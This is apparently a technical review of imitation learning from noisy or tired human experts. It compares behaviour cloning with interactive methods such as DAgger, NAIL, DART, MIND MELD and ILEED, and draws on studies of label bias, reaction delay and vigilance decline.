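Noise does far more damage when the expert's errors change what happens next. Sekhari and colleagues show this with a branching path where the expert takes the right branch at each fork with probability 3/4, and only one of the final branches earns the higher reward. With 100 forks, the expert takes the right branch every time in about one run in 3 trillion, so the last forks on the right path hardly ever appear in recorded runs.

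An interactive learner can walk to each fork itself and ask the expert which way to go. By the repeated-label formula, the learner can identify the whole path with 95% confidence from 61 answers at each of the 100 forks, or 6,100 in all.

Sekhari and colleagues state that the learner needs on the order of 2^T recorded runs. One case in their proof supports only order (4/3)^T, which is about what this example requires, because a learner could find the path by majority vote at each fork in turn. Both numbers grow exponentially with T. The result also covers methods like AggreVaTe, because a noisy expert wanders off the path while finishing the learner's run.

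Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, extend the comparison to policy classes and tasks in general. Their noisy expert follows the policy

π*_η = (1 − η)π* + ην.

At each step, the expert follows the ideal policy π* with probability 1 − η, and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν that can depend on the state. A draw from ν can be right by chance, so η can be a little higher than the actual error rate. The learner's goal is to match π*, not the noisy expert.

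They measure success by D, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and those of the ideal policy. D is 0 if the two produce the same runs equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same run. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that, without noise, behaviour cloning shrinks D in proportion to (log B)/N for N recorded runs and B candidate policies, whatever the length of a run.

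Noise multiplies the bound for recorded runs by about (1 − η)^−(T+2), even if the learner knows η and ν exactly and the ideal policy never acts at random. Sriraman and colleagues show that this growth is real using a chain of states in which every wrong action leads to a dead end. Two candidate policies differ only in the last state. At 10% noise and 100 steps, about one recorded run in 34,000 reaches that state, and the rest contain no information about which policy is right.

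An interactive learner's own runs need not contain the expert's slips. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, gives each policy in the class a weight. In each round it runs the weighted mixture and asks the noisy expert for a label at every step. It then raises the weights of the policies that make those labels likely, after allowing for the noise. After N rounds, the expected value of D is at most of order (T/(1 − η))·√(log B/N).

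The table compares how many runs the two bounds require when the ideal policy may act at random. Each figure is the factor that multiplies log B/D², with constants omitted.

| Noise and length of run | Recorded runs | Interactive runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 100 steps | 175 | 10,200 |
| 10%, 100 steps | 418,000 | 12,300 |
| 10%, 200 steps | 16 billion | 49,400 |

At 1% noise, which means one expected slip per run, learning from recorded runs has the lower figure. Interactive learning has a clearly lower figure once the expert slips many times per run. In that case, doubling the length of a run multiplies the interactive figure by 4 and the recorded one by about 38,000.

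### When the learner does not know the noise

NAIL requires the values of η and ν, which nobody would know for a person. Without them, the labels may not determine what the expert intended. If someone answers left 80% of the time in some state, they may always mean left and slip 20% of the time, or they may want a mixture of left and right. Both explanations predict the same labels, so more labels cannot show which is right.

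Sriraman and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the expert always intends the same action in the same state. They also assume that η is at most some ceiling α, and that ν never gives any single action a probability above ρ. A second algorithm, NAILGUN, has to know these two ceilings but not η or ν themselves. It acts on the weighted vote of the policies and multiplies a policy's weight by a fixed factor each time the policy matches a label. The expected value of D is then at most of order

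log B/((1 − α(1 + ρ))²N),

which does not depend on the length of a run. The expert gives the intended action with probability at least 1 − α and any other action with probability at most αρ. So 1 − α(1 + ρ) is the smallest margin that the ceilings allow, and the price of noise is once more one over the margin squared.

If a fifth of the labels in the running example come from a coin toss between left and right, one label in ten is wrong. With a million candidate policies, the constants in the proof then give a rough estimate of 8,300 runs, or 830,000 labels, to bring the expected extra cost down to 1. Li and Zhang's method needed about 4,000 labels for the same target with an expert who made no errors. Part of the difference is that the NAILGUN bound, like RAVIOLI's, ignores the recovery cost and counts a run as a total failure if it contains any mistake.

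### On-policy distillation from a noisy teacher

On-policy distillation, in which a student language model writes text and a teacher model gives feedback on each token, is already a form of interaction with an expert. The standard version samples the text from the student's own probabilities. Sriraman and colleagues' analysis suggests instead having the student write as it will in use, which in their tests means always choosing its most likely token. They compared this change with standard distillation and with cloning, training the models by ordinary gradient descent without NAIL's weights over policies.

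The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing down each running total. At each step, the teacher had a 0.2 probability of replacing its answer with a random digit. After one wrong total, all its later answers were random. Only about 3 in 1,000 recorded runs were free of errors. Both versions with the change reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and both versions of standard distillation learned nothing from more than a million runs. When the teacher made no errors, cloning learned fastest.

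The rule about later answers explains why the way the student chose its tokens mattered so much. In the interactive methods, the teacher's mistakes appeared only in the labels, but the student's wrong totals became part of the text. A student that sampled its tokens at random often wrote a wrong total, which made the teacher's answers useless for the rest of the run. The errors were therefore not independent, which makes the test harsher than the conditions the theory assumes. In further tests with shorter sums and less noise, cloning did better, and a little noise sometimes helped it, presumably by showing it unusual states.

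The second task used GSM-8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The teacher was the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version. To make the teacher noisy, Sriraman and colleagues raised its sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The teacher's accuracy fell from 60% to 0%. Cloning and standard distillation from this teacher left the student at 0%, below the 9% it scored before training. One version with the change, which scores the student's tokens by their probability under the teacher, raised the student's accuracy above 9%. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent on whether the other version, which trains on tokens drawn from the teacher, also raised it above 9%.

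Raising the temperature flattens a teacher's probabilities but keeps them in the same order, so the likeliest token at each point stays ahead of the others. A teacher that never solves a problem can therefore still be useful, because its errors accumulate only when it has to write a whole solution by itself.

Sriraman and colleagues designed both tests to show a large effect, and neither involved people. All the interactive methods also beat cloning by a wide margin when the GSM-8K teacher was clean, so noise cannot explain that result. A more likely reason is that the smaller student cannot fully copy the teacher.

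### Wrong labels and wrong actions

An older simulation, in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), seems to contradict all this. It used 100 randomly generated grids of 15 by 15 squares, in which a robot had 30 steps to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding penalty squares. The expert was a program that had computed the best action for every square. The learner was a decision tree up to 100 levels deep, flexible enough to represent the expert's policy and also to overfit.

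Laskey and colleagues then made each label random with probability 0.3. Both cloning and DAgger needed more data than before but still reached the expert's performance at a similar rate. Under Sekhari and Sriraman's theory, one might have expected cloning to fall far behind DAgger.

The difference is that Laskey and colleagues corrupted the label after the expert had acted. The expert still took the right action, so every recorded run visited the right squares, and 30% of those visits carried a random label. More runs added more labels for the same squares, and the errors averaged out. In the noisy-expert model, the wrong action also moves the robot, so the robot may never reach the states that the learner most needs. The problem is milder on a grid, because a robot that steps the wrong way can usually step back.

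The appropriate model depends on how the person gives the labels. Slips affect only the labels when someone labels stored images, or in DAgger when the learner has sole control. When someone records demonstrations by steering, their slips move the car. Human-gated corrections are in between, since the person's slips move the car only during a takeover. At 10% noise, a five-step takeover has a 59% chance of containing no slips, compared with about 0.003% for a 100-step run.

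Real drivers also notice and correct most of their slips, which the worst-case examples do not allow. A recording of a slip and its correction contains recovery behaviour that clean demonstrations lack. DART, a method cited by Sriraman and colleagues, deliberately disturbs the expert's actions during recording to capture this behaviour.

### What the guarantees still assume

All the guarantees for noisy experts assume that the developer has chosen in advance a policy class that contains the right answer. RAVIOLI has the strictest requirement, because its class must contain the expert's label probabilities in every state, including how often the expert slips. NAIL and NAILGUN only need the class to contain the ideal policy, but they also need information about the noise. A large neural network may be able to represent something close to the ideal policy, but the algorithms would then have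 to search or weight far more policies than they can handle.

They also rely on independent errors. Fifteen answers in a row from one person are not independent, because the person remembers the previous answer and may misread the scene in the same way each time. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and half of these errors come from states the expert always misreads. Majority voting removes the random half and leaves the other 5%, however many times the learner asks. The bound in the running example then stops falling at 10.

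The last assumption is that the expert's error rate stays fixed. At 10% noise, the majority of fifteen answers is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. If noise rises with workload and reaches 30% by the end of a session, the majority is wrong 5% of the time. Asking each question fifteen times also adds to that workload.

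## Systematic errors when people label someone else's run

Averaging removes only the errors that point in different directions. Suppose a person's steering labels scatter by about 5 degrees around the right angle and also lean 5 degrees to the left every time. With a constant error b and random errors of typical size σ, the average of n independent labels has a mean squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

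With 25 labels, the mean squared error is 25 + 1, which gives a typical error of 5.1 degrees, compared with 1 degree if there were no lean. A million labels would only reduce the error from 5.1 degrees to 5.

### Steering a car that does not respond

A driver turns the wheel, feels the car respond and adjusts within a fraction of a second, so they don't need to know in advance exactly how far to turn it. In DAgger, the learner's action moves the car, so the person has to label the right steering angle without finding out how the car would have responded to it.

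Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017), in *DART*, call this kind of labelling "quite unnatural", because people normally keep adjusting their actions until they get the effect they want. They had used DAgger to teach a robot to push through clutter to a target object, and the robot succeeded 90% of the time after 160 demonstrations. When they tried to retrain it with other people as experts, most of these people found the labelling very hard.

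When people label in real time, their labels lag by their reaction time. If that is half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres before the label changes. The first images of every left-hand bend then carry the label "straight on", and the first images after it still carry "left". A learner that sees only the images will start and finish every turn about 7 metres late. Slowing the recording down reduces the delay but makes labelling take longer.

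People differ in how they go wrong. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, asked 34 people to correct a simulated car with a steering wheel that had no effect on it. Some turned the wheel too far and others not far enough. Some corrected late, and others turned before they needed to. (Overcorrection of this kind is a misjudgement, though people also overcorrect on purpose to influence the learner.)

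Labeling is also harder because a half-trained policy gets into states that the expert would have avoided, and DAgger collects labels in those states by design. The expert has the least practice there, and the right action is often more complicated than in normal operation.

### The ten-person singulation study

In the same 2016 paper as their grid simulations, Laskey and colleagues compared cloning and DAgger when humans did the teaching. The robot's task was singulation, pushing one object clear of a cluster. Four fibreboard pieces, each about 10 cm across, lay together on a table. A run succeeded if the centre of at least one piece was 10 cm or more from the centres of all the others at the end. At each step, the robot could rotate its base by up to 1.5 degrees and move its arm in or out by up to 1 cm. A neural network chose both movements from an overhead camera image, reduced to a black-and-white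 outline of the objects.

The teachers were ten students at the University of California, Berkeley, who knew about robotics but not about the two learning methods. Each watched a trained robot do the task and practised both ways of teaching five times. Each student then steered the robot through 20 runs with a game controller, and both methods used these runs. For cloning, the student steered another 40. For DAgger, the robot made 20 runs under its own policy, the student labelled them, and the network was retrained on all the data so far. This process was then repeated once, so each method's final policy learned from 60 runs. The order of the two methods varied between students, and sessions averaged two hours.

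To label a run, the student watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to set the movement the robot should have made. An overlay showed the size of that movement.

With human teachers, the cloned policies succeeded in about 60% of tests from 30 new starting positions and the DAgger policies in about 40%, a gap that Laskey and colleagues report was statistically significant. In the earlier grid tests, which used a flawless simulated expert, DAgger beat cloning when the policy was a simple linear classifier and matched it when the policy was a flexible decision tree. The two experiments used different tasks as well as different teachers.

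The paper's two explanations are that the states DAgger visits are harder to learn and that people label those states badly. On runs held back from training, the DAgger networks missed the person's choice by an average of 3.4 mm and 0.014 radians, compared with 2.1 mm and 0.009 radians for cloning. Either explanation could account for that difference.

A follow-up test isolated the labelling by having five of the students each steer five more runs and then try to reproduce their own movements with the labelling tool. The states were familiar, and the correct label was whatever the student had just done. The correlation between the labels and the original movements was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for moving the arm in or out, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Squaring these correlations shows that the labels and movements shared 36% of their variation for rotation and 5% for the arm.

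So the labels missed much of what these students had intended, even in states they had chosen themselves. However, the correlations do not show how much of the error was systematic. A student who labelled every movement at twice its real size would still get a correlation of 1. Random scatter lowers the correlation, but it would average out with more data. Laskey, Lee and Goldberg suggest only that DAgger "may add systematic noise".

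The samples are also small: the success rates come from ten people and the correlations from five. Everyone used the same labelling tool on the same task. DAgger had only two rounds of labelling, whereas the kart in Ross and colleagues' experiment needed fifteen to stop falling off the track.

### A wrong policy from perfect labels

Laskey and colleagues also prove that DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data and an expert who labels every state correctly. In their example, the robot goes left or right at each of three steps, and the learner can choose between only two policies, "always left" and "always right".

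The expert goes left at the first step. Going left at that step fails one time in four and puts the robot on the right side. Every other move works. The expert then goes left twice more if the robot is on the left side, or right twice if it is on the right side.

The table gives the average number of steps per run at which each policy disagrees with the expert.

| Policy | On its own runs | On the runs of "always right" |
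|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 |

"Always left" is the better policy, because it disagrees with the expert less often on its own runs. Cloning learns this policy given enough expert runs, because left is the more common action in them, with an average of 2.5 lefts and 0.5 rights per run.

DAgger begins with a limited number of expert runs, which can be unrepresentative. If the first move failed in more than three quarters of them, "right" labels outnumber "left" labels and the first policy is "always right". That policy takes the robot to the right side every time, and the expert labels each run left, right, right, so "right" stays in the majority. The probability of this is 1 in 4 with one expert run, 1 in 64 with three, and about 1 in 2,400 with ten. It shrinks exponentially with the number of expert runs but never reaches zero. Laskey and colleagues add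 that a similar result holds if the expert shares control during training.

This is compatible with the no-regret theorem, which compares the learner with the best single policy on the states the learner visited. In the unlucky case, "always right" disagrees with a third of the labels on those states and "always left" with two thirds. "Always right" is therefore the best policy in hindsight, and the learner's average regret goes to zero, while the hindsight error ε_N stays at 1/3. With three steps, the bound uTε_N equals u, the most that one wrong action can worsen a run, and "always right" takes one wrong action per run. The theorem does not guarantee that ε_N will be small, nor does it rule out a better policy outside the sequence. Validation doesn't help either, because DAgger only picks among policies it has trained, and "always left" is not one of them.

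In Li and Zhang's skiing example, every no-regret learner also ends up with the worse of two policies, whereas here the outcome depends on luck in the first few runs. Laskey and colleagues illustrate this with a racing car that reaches a fork between a paved road and a muddy track. A poor first policy takes the track, and from then on the expert's labels show how best to drive through mud. The learner can agree with nearly all of these labels and still lose the race. The expert's mistakes in the first demonstrations make a poor first policy more likely.

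A simulation in the paper produced a similar failure without the unlucky start. A robot had to reach a target. In one region, which the expert's own runs avoided, the robot became four times as heavy and needed a different steering rule. Cloning stayed out of that region and matched the expert. DAgger entered it, had to fit a single linear rule to labels from both inside and outside the region, and never converged.

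Both examples depend on a policy class too limited to copy the expert. A neural network could learn to go left on one side and right on the other, so the theorem alone does not explain the students' results.

### Errors that last from one step to the next

Some errors average out to zero in the long run but persist for several steps. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot demonstrating how to fly a drone in a steady wind.

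Suppose the pilot is trying to follow a straight line and always intends to steer back by half of the drone's distance x from it. Each gust pushes the drone at two successive steps. The log records the actual movement, which is −0.5x plus the current gust plus the previous one. The previous gust has already moved the drone once, so when the drone is left of the line, the wind is more likely than not still pushing it left. If the gusts are independent and equally strong on average, a linear fit to unlimited data gives −0.25x. The cloned policy therefore corrects half as strongly as the pilot and, in the same wind, strays about 40% further from the line.

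Asking the pilot solves this particular problem, because the wind affects the drone but not the pilot's answer. The pilot's label for position x is therefore −0.5x. Swamy and colleagues note this advantage of DAgger but point out that many applications have no expert available to query. They instead use instrumental variables, a technique from economics that needs a quantity that helps to predict the current state but is unrelated to the current error. The drone's position one step earlier qualifies, because neither of the gusts in the current movement had affected it yet. In the example, dividing the earlier position's covariance with the current movement by its covariance with the current position gives exactly −0.5.

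Two algorithms based on this idea beat cloning on three simulated control tasks, where the experts were trained policies with artificial noise. The longer a disturbance lasts, the further back the learner has to look, and older positions are less informative about the present one.

A person's misjudgements can also persist, and asking again does not remove them. Someone who misreads the camera angle at the start of a video may carry the same error into every label of the run. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) model each recorded action as the intended action plus an error. They show that a learner with only recorded runs can separate the two if errors more than a known number of steps apart are independent, but not if errors can be correlated across the whole run.

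A constant error can't be recovered even under their assumptions. They set the average error to zero "without loss of generality", treating any constant as part of the expert's policy. To find out that someone always steers 5 degrees too far left, a developer needs evidence outside that person's labels, such as known answers, task results, or other people's labels.

### When several people are right in different ways

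Other people's labels add a difficulty, because two experts can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle. Half of the labels are 20 degrees left and half are 20 degrees right, and both are safe. Under squared error, a common training loss for steering angles, the options compare as follows.

- Going straight on is 20 degrees from every label, for an average squared error of 400.
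- Going left matches half of the labels and is 40 degrees from the rest, for an average of 800. Going right scores the same.

Training therefore favours the average of left and right, the only one of the three options that ends in a collision. Treating left and right as separate choices avoids this, but a policy that randomly picks a side at each step can still weave into the obstacle, so it has to keep to one side long enough to get past.

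The Diffusion Policy method can represent several different paths instead of blending them into one. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can approach it from the left or the right. Shi, Chen and colleagues regard such differences as useful strategies for a robot to learn, but differences in speed as harmful.

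Speed matters because many current robot policies predict a chunk, a fixed number of future movements, from each camera image. If one operator moves twice as fast as another along the same path, the fast operator's chunk ends twice as far along it. The same image then has two conflicting labels even though both operators took the same path. Shi and colleagues trained a second network to predict the usual speed in each situation from the camera images. They resampled every recorded chunk to bring it closer to that speed while keeping its path.

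They tested this on a real robot with GO-1, a large model. They trained it on a tenth of AgiBot World, which contains more than a million runs by skilled operators. The scores range from 0 to 1.

| Task | Original speeds | Evened-out speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Fold shorts | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Make a sandwich | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Wipe a table | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.53 |

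In a further test on the sandwich and table tasks, 60 evened-out demonstrations taught the robot more than 120 original ones.

These results show that inconsistent speeds are harmful even with skilled operators and a very large dataset. Differences between people may not explain all of the inconsistency, since one operator's speed also varies from run to run. The data were demonstrations rather than labels on a learner's runs, so the operators could feel, or at least see, the effects of what they did. The method pulls everyone towards the average, so if all the operators hesitate before pouring, the corrected data keep the hesitation. Shi and colleagues also rule the method out for tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

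### Giving the person back the controls

One way to avoid blind labelling is to let the person steer. Human-gated takeover does this when the learner is in trouble. DART has the person steer the whole time and slightly disturbs their actions during recording. It sets the size and direction of these disturbances to resemble the errors of the policy trained so far.

Laskey and colleagues tested DART with four people who taught a robot to reach an object in clutter, and report that it performed 62% better than behavior cloning. They also taught a robot to make a bed from 50 demonstrations. With unfamiliar objects on the bed, the DART policy spread the sheet over 97% of it, compared with 63% for the cloned policy. Neither experiment compared DART with DAgger using human labels. In simulations with a programmed expert, DART performed as well as DAgger and took less computing time. DART's small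 disturbances do not produce the large errors that a poor policy makes, so the person gives no corrections for those errors.

### Correcting each person's labels

MIND MELD, developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology, corrects DAgger's labels for the habits of the person who gave them. It works in three stages.

1. The person labels a set of prerecorded drives for which the developers know the right answers. A path planner finds the best route to the goal from each point, and a controller turns the route into a steering angle.
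2. A neural network learns to predict the gap between the person's label and the right answer. Its inputs are the labels given just before and after that moment, and a short list of numbers that describes the person's style.
3. When the person teaches a new task, the network corrects each label before it joins the training data.

Including later labels helps with slow reactions, because the turn the person should have made now often appears in their labels half a second later.

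The developers' best-known figure, a 63% improvement in label quality, comes from the pilot with 34 people. Schrum and colleagues measured it on one calibration drive that they had held back from training, but the network had already learned from the same people's other drives. Nobody used the corrected labels to train a car. The figure therefore doesn't measure label quality for new people or any improvement in driving.

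Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), in *MIND MELD*, ran the larger test. They trained the network on 76 people and tested it on 42 new ones. Labels improved by 55% for the first group and by 37.6% for the second. The second figure is the better guide to what a new user could expect. Each of the 42 then taught a simulated car to reach an orange ball by three methods, in random order. With corrected labels, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with plain DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with cloning. The advantage over DAgger tended to be larger for people who corrected later (correlation 0.36).

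Plain DAgger also did better than cloning in this study. Its cars finished an average of 24.8 units from the ball, compared with 28.2 for cloning and 20.4 for MIND MELD. This is the opposite of the singulation result, and it comes from four times as many people. Poor labels evidently don't always outweigh the benefit of practising in the learner's own states. The two studies differ in too many ways, including the task and the use of a steering wheel instead of a mouse, to show when one effect is larger than the other.

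The main practical obstacle is that the calibration drives require known right answers. If a planner can compute those everywhere, a developer hardly needs a person. The method makes sense when the answers are available in a practice setting, such as a simulator with known obstacles, but not in the real task. It also assumes that people make the same errors in both settings. The test drive in the 2022 study was new but similar to the calibration drives.

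The network corrects labels from the pattern of labels alone, without the camera image, so it has little chance of catching an error that a person makes only at, say, badly lit junctions. The design also assumes a single right answer for each moment, so it would treat a driver's preference for the scenic route as bad steering. Finally, Schrum and colleagues assume that each person's style stays constant, though they expect it to change over longer periods.

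A follow-up, *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), used the estimated style to coach the person. It also added a network that estimates a person's errors while they teach a task, without known answers for that task. The coaching reduced two kinds of error in people's demonstrations, and the robot then learned new tasks better. The evidence for the robot's improvement is weaker (p = 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05).

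### Estimating skill without known answers

If several people have done the same task, their agreement can replace known answers. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed ILEED, which learns the policy while estimating each person's skill in each kind of state. It requires a record of who gave each demonstration, but not of how skilled they are.

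For a choice among |A| actions, ILEED assumes that person i acts in state s according to

π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s)π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s))/|A|.

The skill ρ_i(s) ranges from 0, where the person picks an action at random, to 1, where they follow the ideal policy π*. The algorithm searches for the policy and skills that together make the recorded actions most likely.

Suppose there are two actions and the ideal policy always takes the same one in a given state. In that state, a person with a skill of 0.9 chooses the right action 95% of the time, and a person with a skill of 0.2 chooses it 60% of the time. Under the model, one action by the first person outweighs seven contrary actions by the second. The weights can reverse in another state, so the learner can take openings from one chess player and endgames from another, and its policy can be better than any of the people it learned from.

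Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on simulated grid worlds, human demonstrations of robot tasks and human chess endgames. It beat the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. All 23 settings used recorded demonstrations, so the results do not show how well ILEED would work on labels for a learner's runs.

ILEED's formula treats poor skill as randomness. It cannot represent someone who is reliably wrong, since even a skill of 0 means choosing the right action as often as any other. ILEED can discount one person in five who always turns too late, because the others disagree. But if all five turn too late, their agreement looks like skill, and the learner copies the delay. Blind labelling can easily cause this shared error, because everyone who uses the same video and mouse lacks the same feedback.

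Even without a shared bias, it may not be possible to determine from the data how skilled people are, because a mixture of left and right can again come from slips or from intention. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can distinguish the two under certain conditions, for example if the skills each state requires are known in advance and the states overlap enough in those skills. The estimate of a person's skill in one state then limits the possible estimates for the same person in another.

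## Fatigue and errors that grow with the number of questions

ILEED treats each person's skill in a given kind of state as fixed. But someone may answer the same question less reliably after 500 others than at the start of the day. The label noise η, the rate of wrong labels, then depends on how many questions the learner has already asked. The learner's questions cause some of the noise in its data, so a method that asks more questions to deal with noise can increase it.

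### When more labels give a worse answer

Suppose the learner asks the expert forty times whether to go left or right in one state. The expert answers the first ten questions while fresh, with η = 0.1, and the other thirty while tired, with η = 0.4. The table shows how often a vote picks the wrong action if the errors are independent and a coin toss settles ties.

| Answers in the vote | How they count | Wrong results per 10,000 |
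|---|---|---|
| 10 fresh | Equally | 9 |
| 10 fresh and 30 tired | Equally | 87 |
| 10 fresh and 30 tired | By reliability | 3.3 |
| 11 fresh | Equally | 3.0 |

The result is almost ten times as likely to be wrong when all forty answers count equally as when only the first ten count. The other thirty, which the expert gives when tired, are still right more often than not, so they raise the correct action's expected lead from 8 votes to 14. But they triple the typical random variation in that lead, from 1.9 votes to 5.7.

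Hoeffding's inequality gives a rough rule that an extra label helps an equally weighted vote only if its margin is more than half the average margin of the labels already collected. A label's margin is 1 − 2η, where η is its noise rate. After ten labels with a margin of 0.8 each, the next one must have a margin above 0.4, which means a noise rate below 30%.

The remedy is to weight each label by ln((1 − η)/η). A fresh answer gets 2.20 and a tired one 0.41, so one fresh answer counts as much as 5.4 tired ones. With these weights, using all forty answers works better than using only the first ten. But the thirty extra answers help slightly less than one more answer from a fresh expert would have.

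The same holds when fatigue sets in gradually. Suppose the noise rises steadily from 10% at the first question to 50% at the eightieth. By Hoeffding's inequality, a vote that counts all answers equally is most reliable after about 53 questions and then gets worse. A weighted vote does not get worse, but the last third of the questions contributes less than 4% of the evidence, measured by the sum of the squared margins. A policy that pools labels from similar images faces the same trade-off, and a developer can use similar weights in the policy's training loss.

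Setting the weights requires knowing how noisy each label is. If the developer believes that tired answers are wrong 20% of the time when the true figure is 40%, the weighted vote goes wrong 19 times in 10,000, twice as often as if the developer had thrown the tired answers away. The developer can measure the noise by mixing in questions with known answers. But if the expert's true noise is 40%, an estimate from thirty such questions is typically off by 9 percentage points. The questions also add to the expert's workload, and the developer needs a new batch whenever the noise may have changed.

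### Tired labels in DAgger's later rounds

Fatigue can also make DAgger's policies look worse as they get better. Suppose an early policy is wrong in 10% of the states it visits and a later one in 2%, while the expert's label noise rises from 5% on the early policy's states to 20% on the later policy's. The expected measured loss, η + (1 − 2η)e, is then 0.14 for the early policy and 0.212 for the later one, so a developer who chooses by measured loss keeps the worse policy.

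Shuffling the validation states from all the candidate policies before the expert labels them fixes this particular problem. Fatigue then affects every policy equally, and the better policy again has the lower expected loss.

Shuffling cannot help with training labels, because the learner does not reach the states of round ten until the first nine rounds are over. These late states are usually closest to the ones the final policy will visit. If all the training takes place in one sitting, the expert is most tired when labeling them.

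### Measurements of declining accuracy

Research on this kind of decline began in 1943, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators missed German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

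Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) that later studies mostly found the same early drop in group averages, but that individuals rarely follow the average curve closely. A developer therefore can't use a published curve to set the weights for one person's labels.

A tired expert's errors may also be systematic. People may become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, or more reluctant to report one. Hemmerich and colleagues describe recent experiments in which reluctance and lapses of attention predicted the decline in performance more consistently than lost sensitivity did. Reluctance biases the errors toward missed signals. Someone who has watched a mostly competent robot for an hour may let a real mistake pass as normal, and may do so again when the mistake recurs.

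*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop-based study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms (Alshabibi and colleagues, 2020). The radiologists' specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. They therefore raised more false alarms in the late morning, whereas growing reluctance to flag cancer would have produced fewer. If fatigue was the cause, it does not push errors in the same direction in every task. However, the figures do not establish that work caused the drop, because late morning is not the same as the end of a long shift.

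In a second mammography result, performance does decline with workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) takes a curve from Cowley and Gale (1997) in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls falls from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. However, Hemmerich and colleagues cite a mammography study in which the ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline with time. They suggest that high stakes may have helped maintain performance.

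Large drops in accuracy seem to be rare in simple labelling. Mou and colleagues looked at CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". Average accuracy was 94.9%. Eighteen workers' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of the session. Nine of them, or about one in 290 of all workers, had passed the dataset's attention checks.

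Some of the eighteen may have been unlucky. A worker who is steadily right 85% of the time would show a drop of more than ten points in about one session in fifty. The individual curves also differ a lot. One worker was nearly perfect for 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, which looks like someone giving up. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for around twenty images and then recovered completely, which looks more like distraction than fatigue.

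### Longer runs of the same label

Tired people may also stop deciding each case separately and repeat the previous answer. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, looked for this in three students who spent about ten weeks labelling 3,565 tweets in their native Setswana as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches. Over the same period, agreement between the students fell from 0.92 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

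The longer runs are weak evidence by themselves. Randomly shuffling the dataset's positive, negative and neutral labels would give an average run of about 1.6 tweets. A modest change in the mix of tweets could therefore lengthen the runs even if the students considered every tweet carefully. The runs also grew consistently for only two of the three students.

The large fall in agreement has several possible causes. The three students labelled tweets at different times, and the gaps between them grew as the project went on. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches also coincided with tests, deadlines and exam preparation. Fatigue may have contributed, but the students may also have changed their standards between sessions or had less time to spare.

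Speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds in the sixth. But the students sped up most while agreement was still stable, and agreement fell most steeply after their speed had levelled off. They also worked no faster on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

### An experiment with no decline

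Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, studied a task much closer to labelling a learner's actions. Their 18 participants supervised a simulated aircraft whose autopilot turned left or right to avoid obstacles, and judged whether each turn was correct. The autopilot turned the wrong way 40% of the time. Each participant completed two sessions on different days. A session lasted about 75 minutes and included 150 turns, with a break after every 25 turns.

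The participants were right 97.6% of the time, and their accuracy did not change significantly between the beginning and the end. Over the same period, their sleepiness rose from 3.7 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale, and their boredom rose from 4.1 to 6.3 on a scale of 0 to 10. A developer who discounted their labels because they felt tired or bored would have discarded good data.

The experiment made it easy to stay accurate because the simulation froze until the participant answered, the learner made frequent mistakes, and there were regular breaks. Accuracy was so close to 100% that the experiment could also have missed a small decline. A person who labels stored images for DAgger can also take as long as they like, but has to supply the right action rather than just judge the learner's. Supervising a moving robot is harder still, because the robot keeps moving while the person decides.

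### Practice, boredom and the time of day

Accuracy can change during a session for reasons other than fatigue. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) reports two experiments with 123 participants in total. Participants turned a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a moving target while pressing a pedal for every letter except X that appeared on a second screen. They did both tasks together for about 12 minutes, after a session of similar length with the letters alone.

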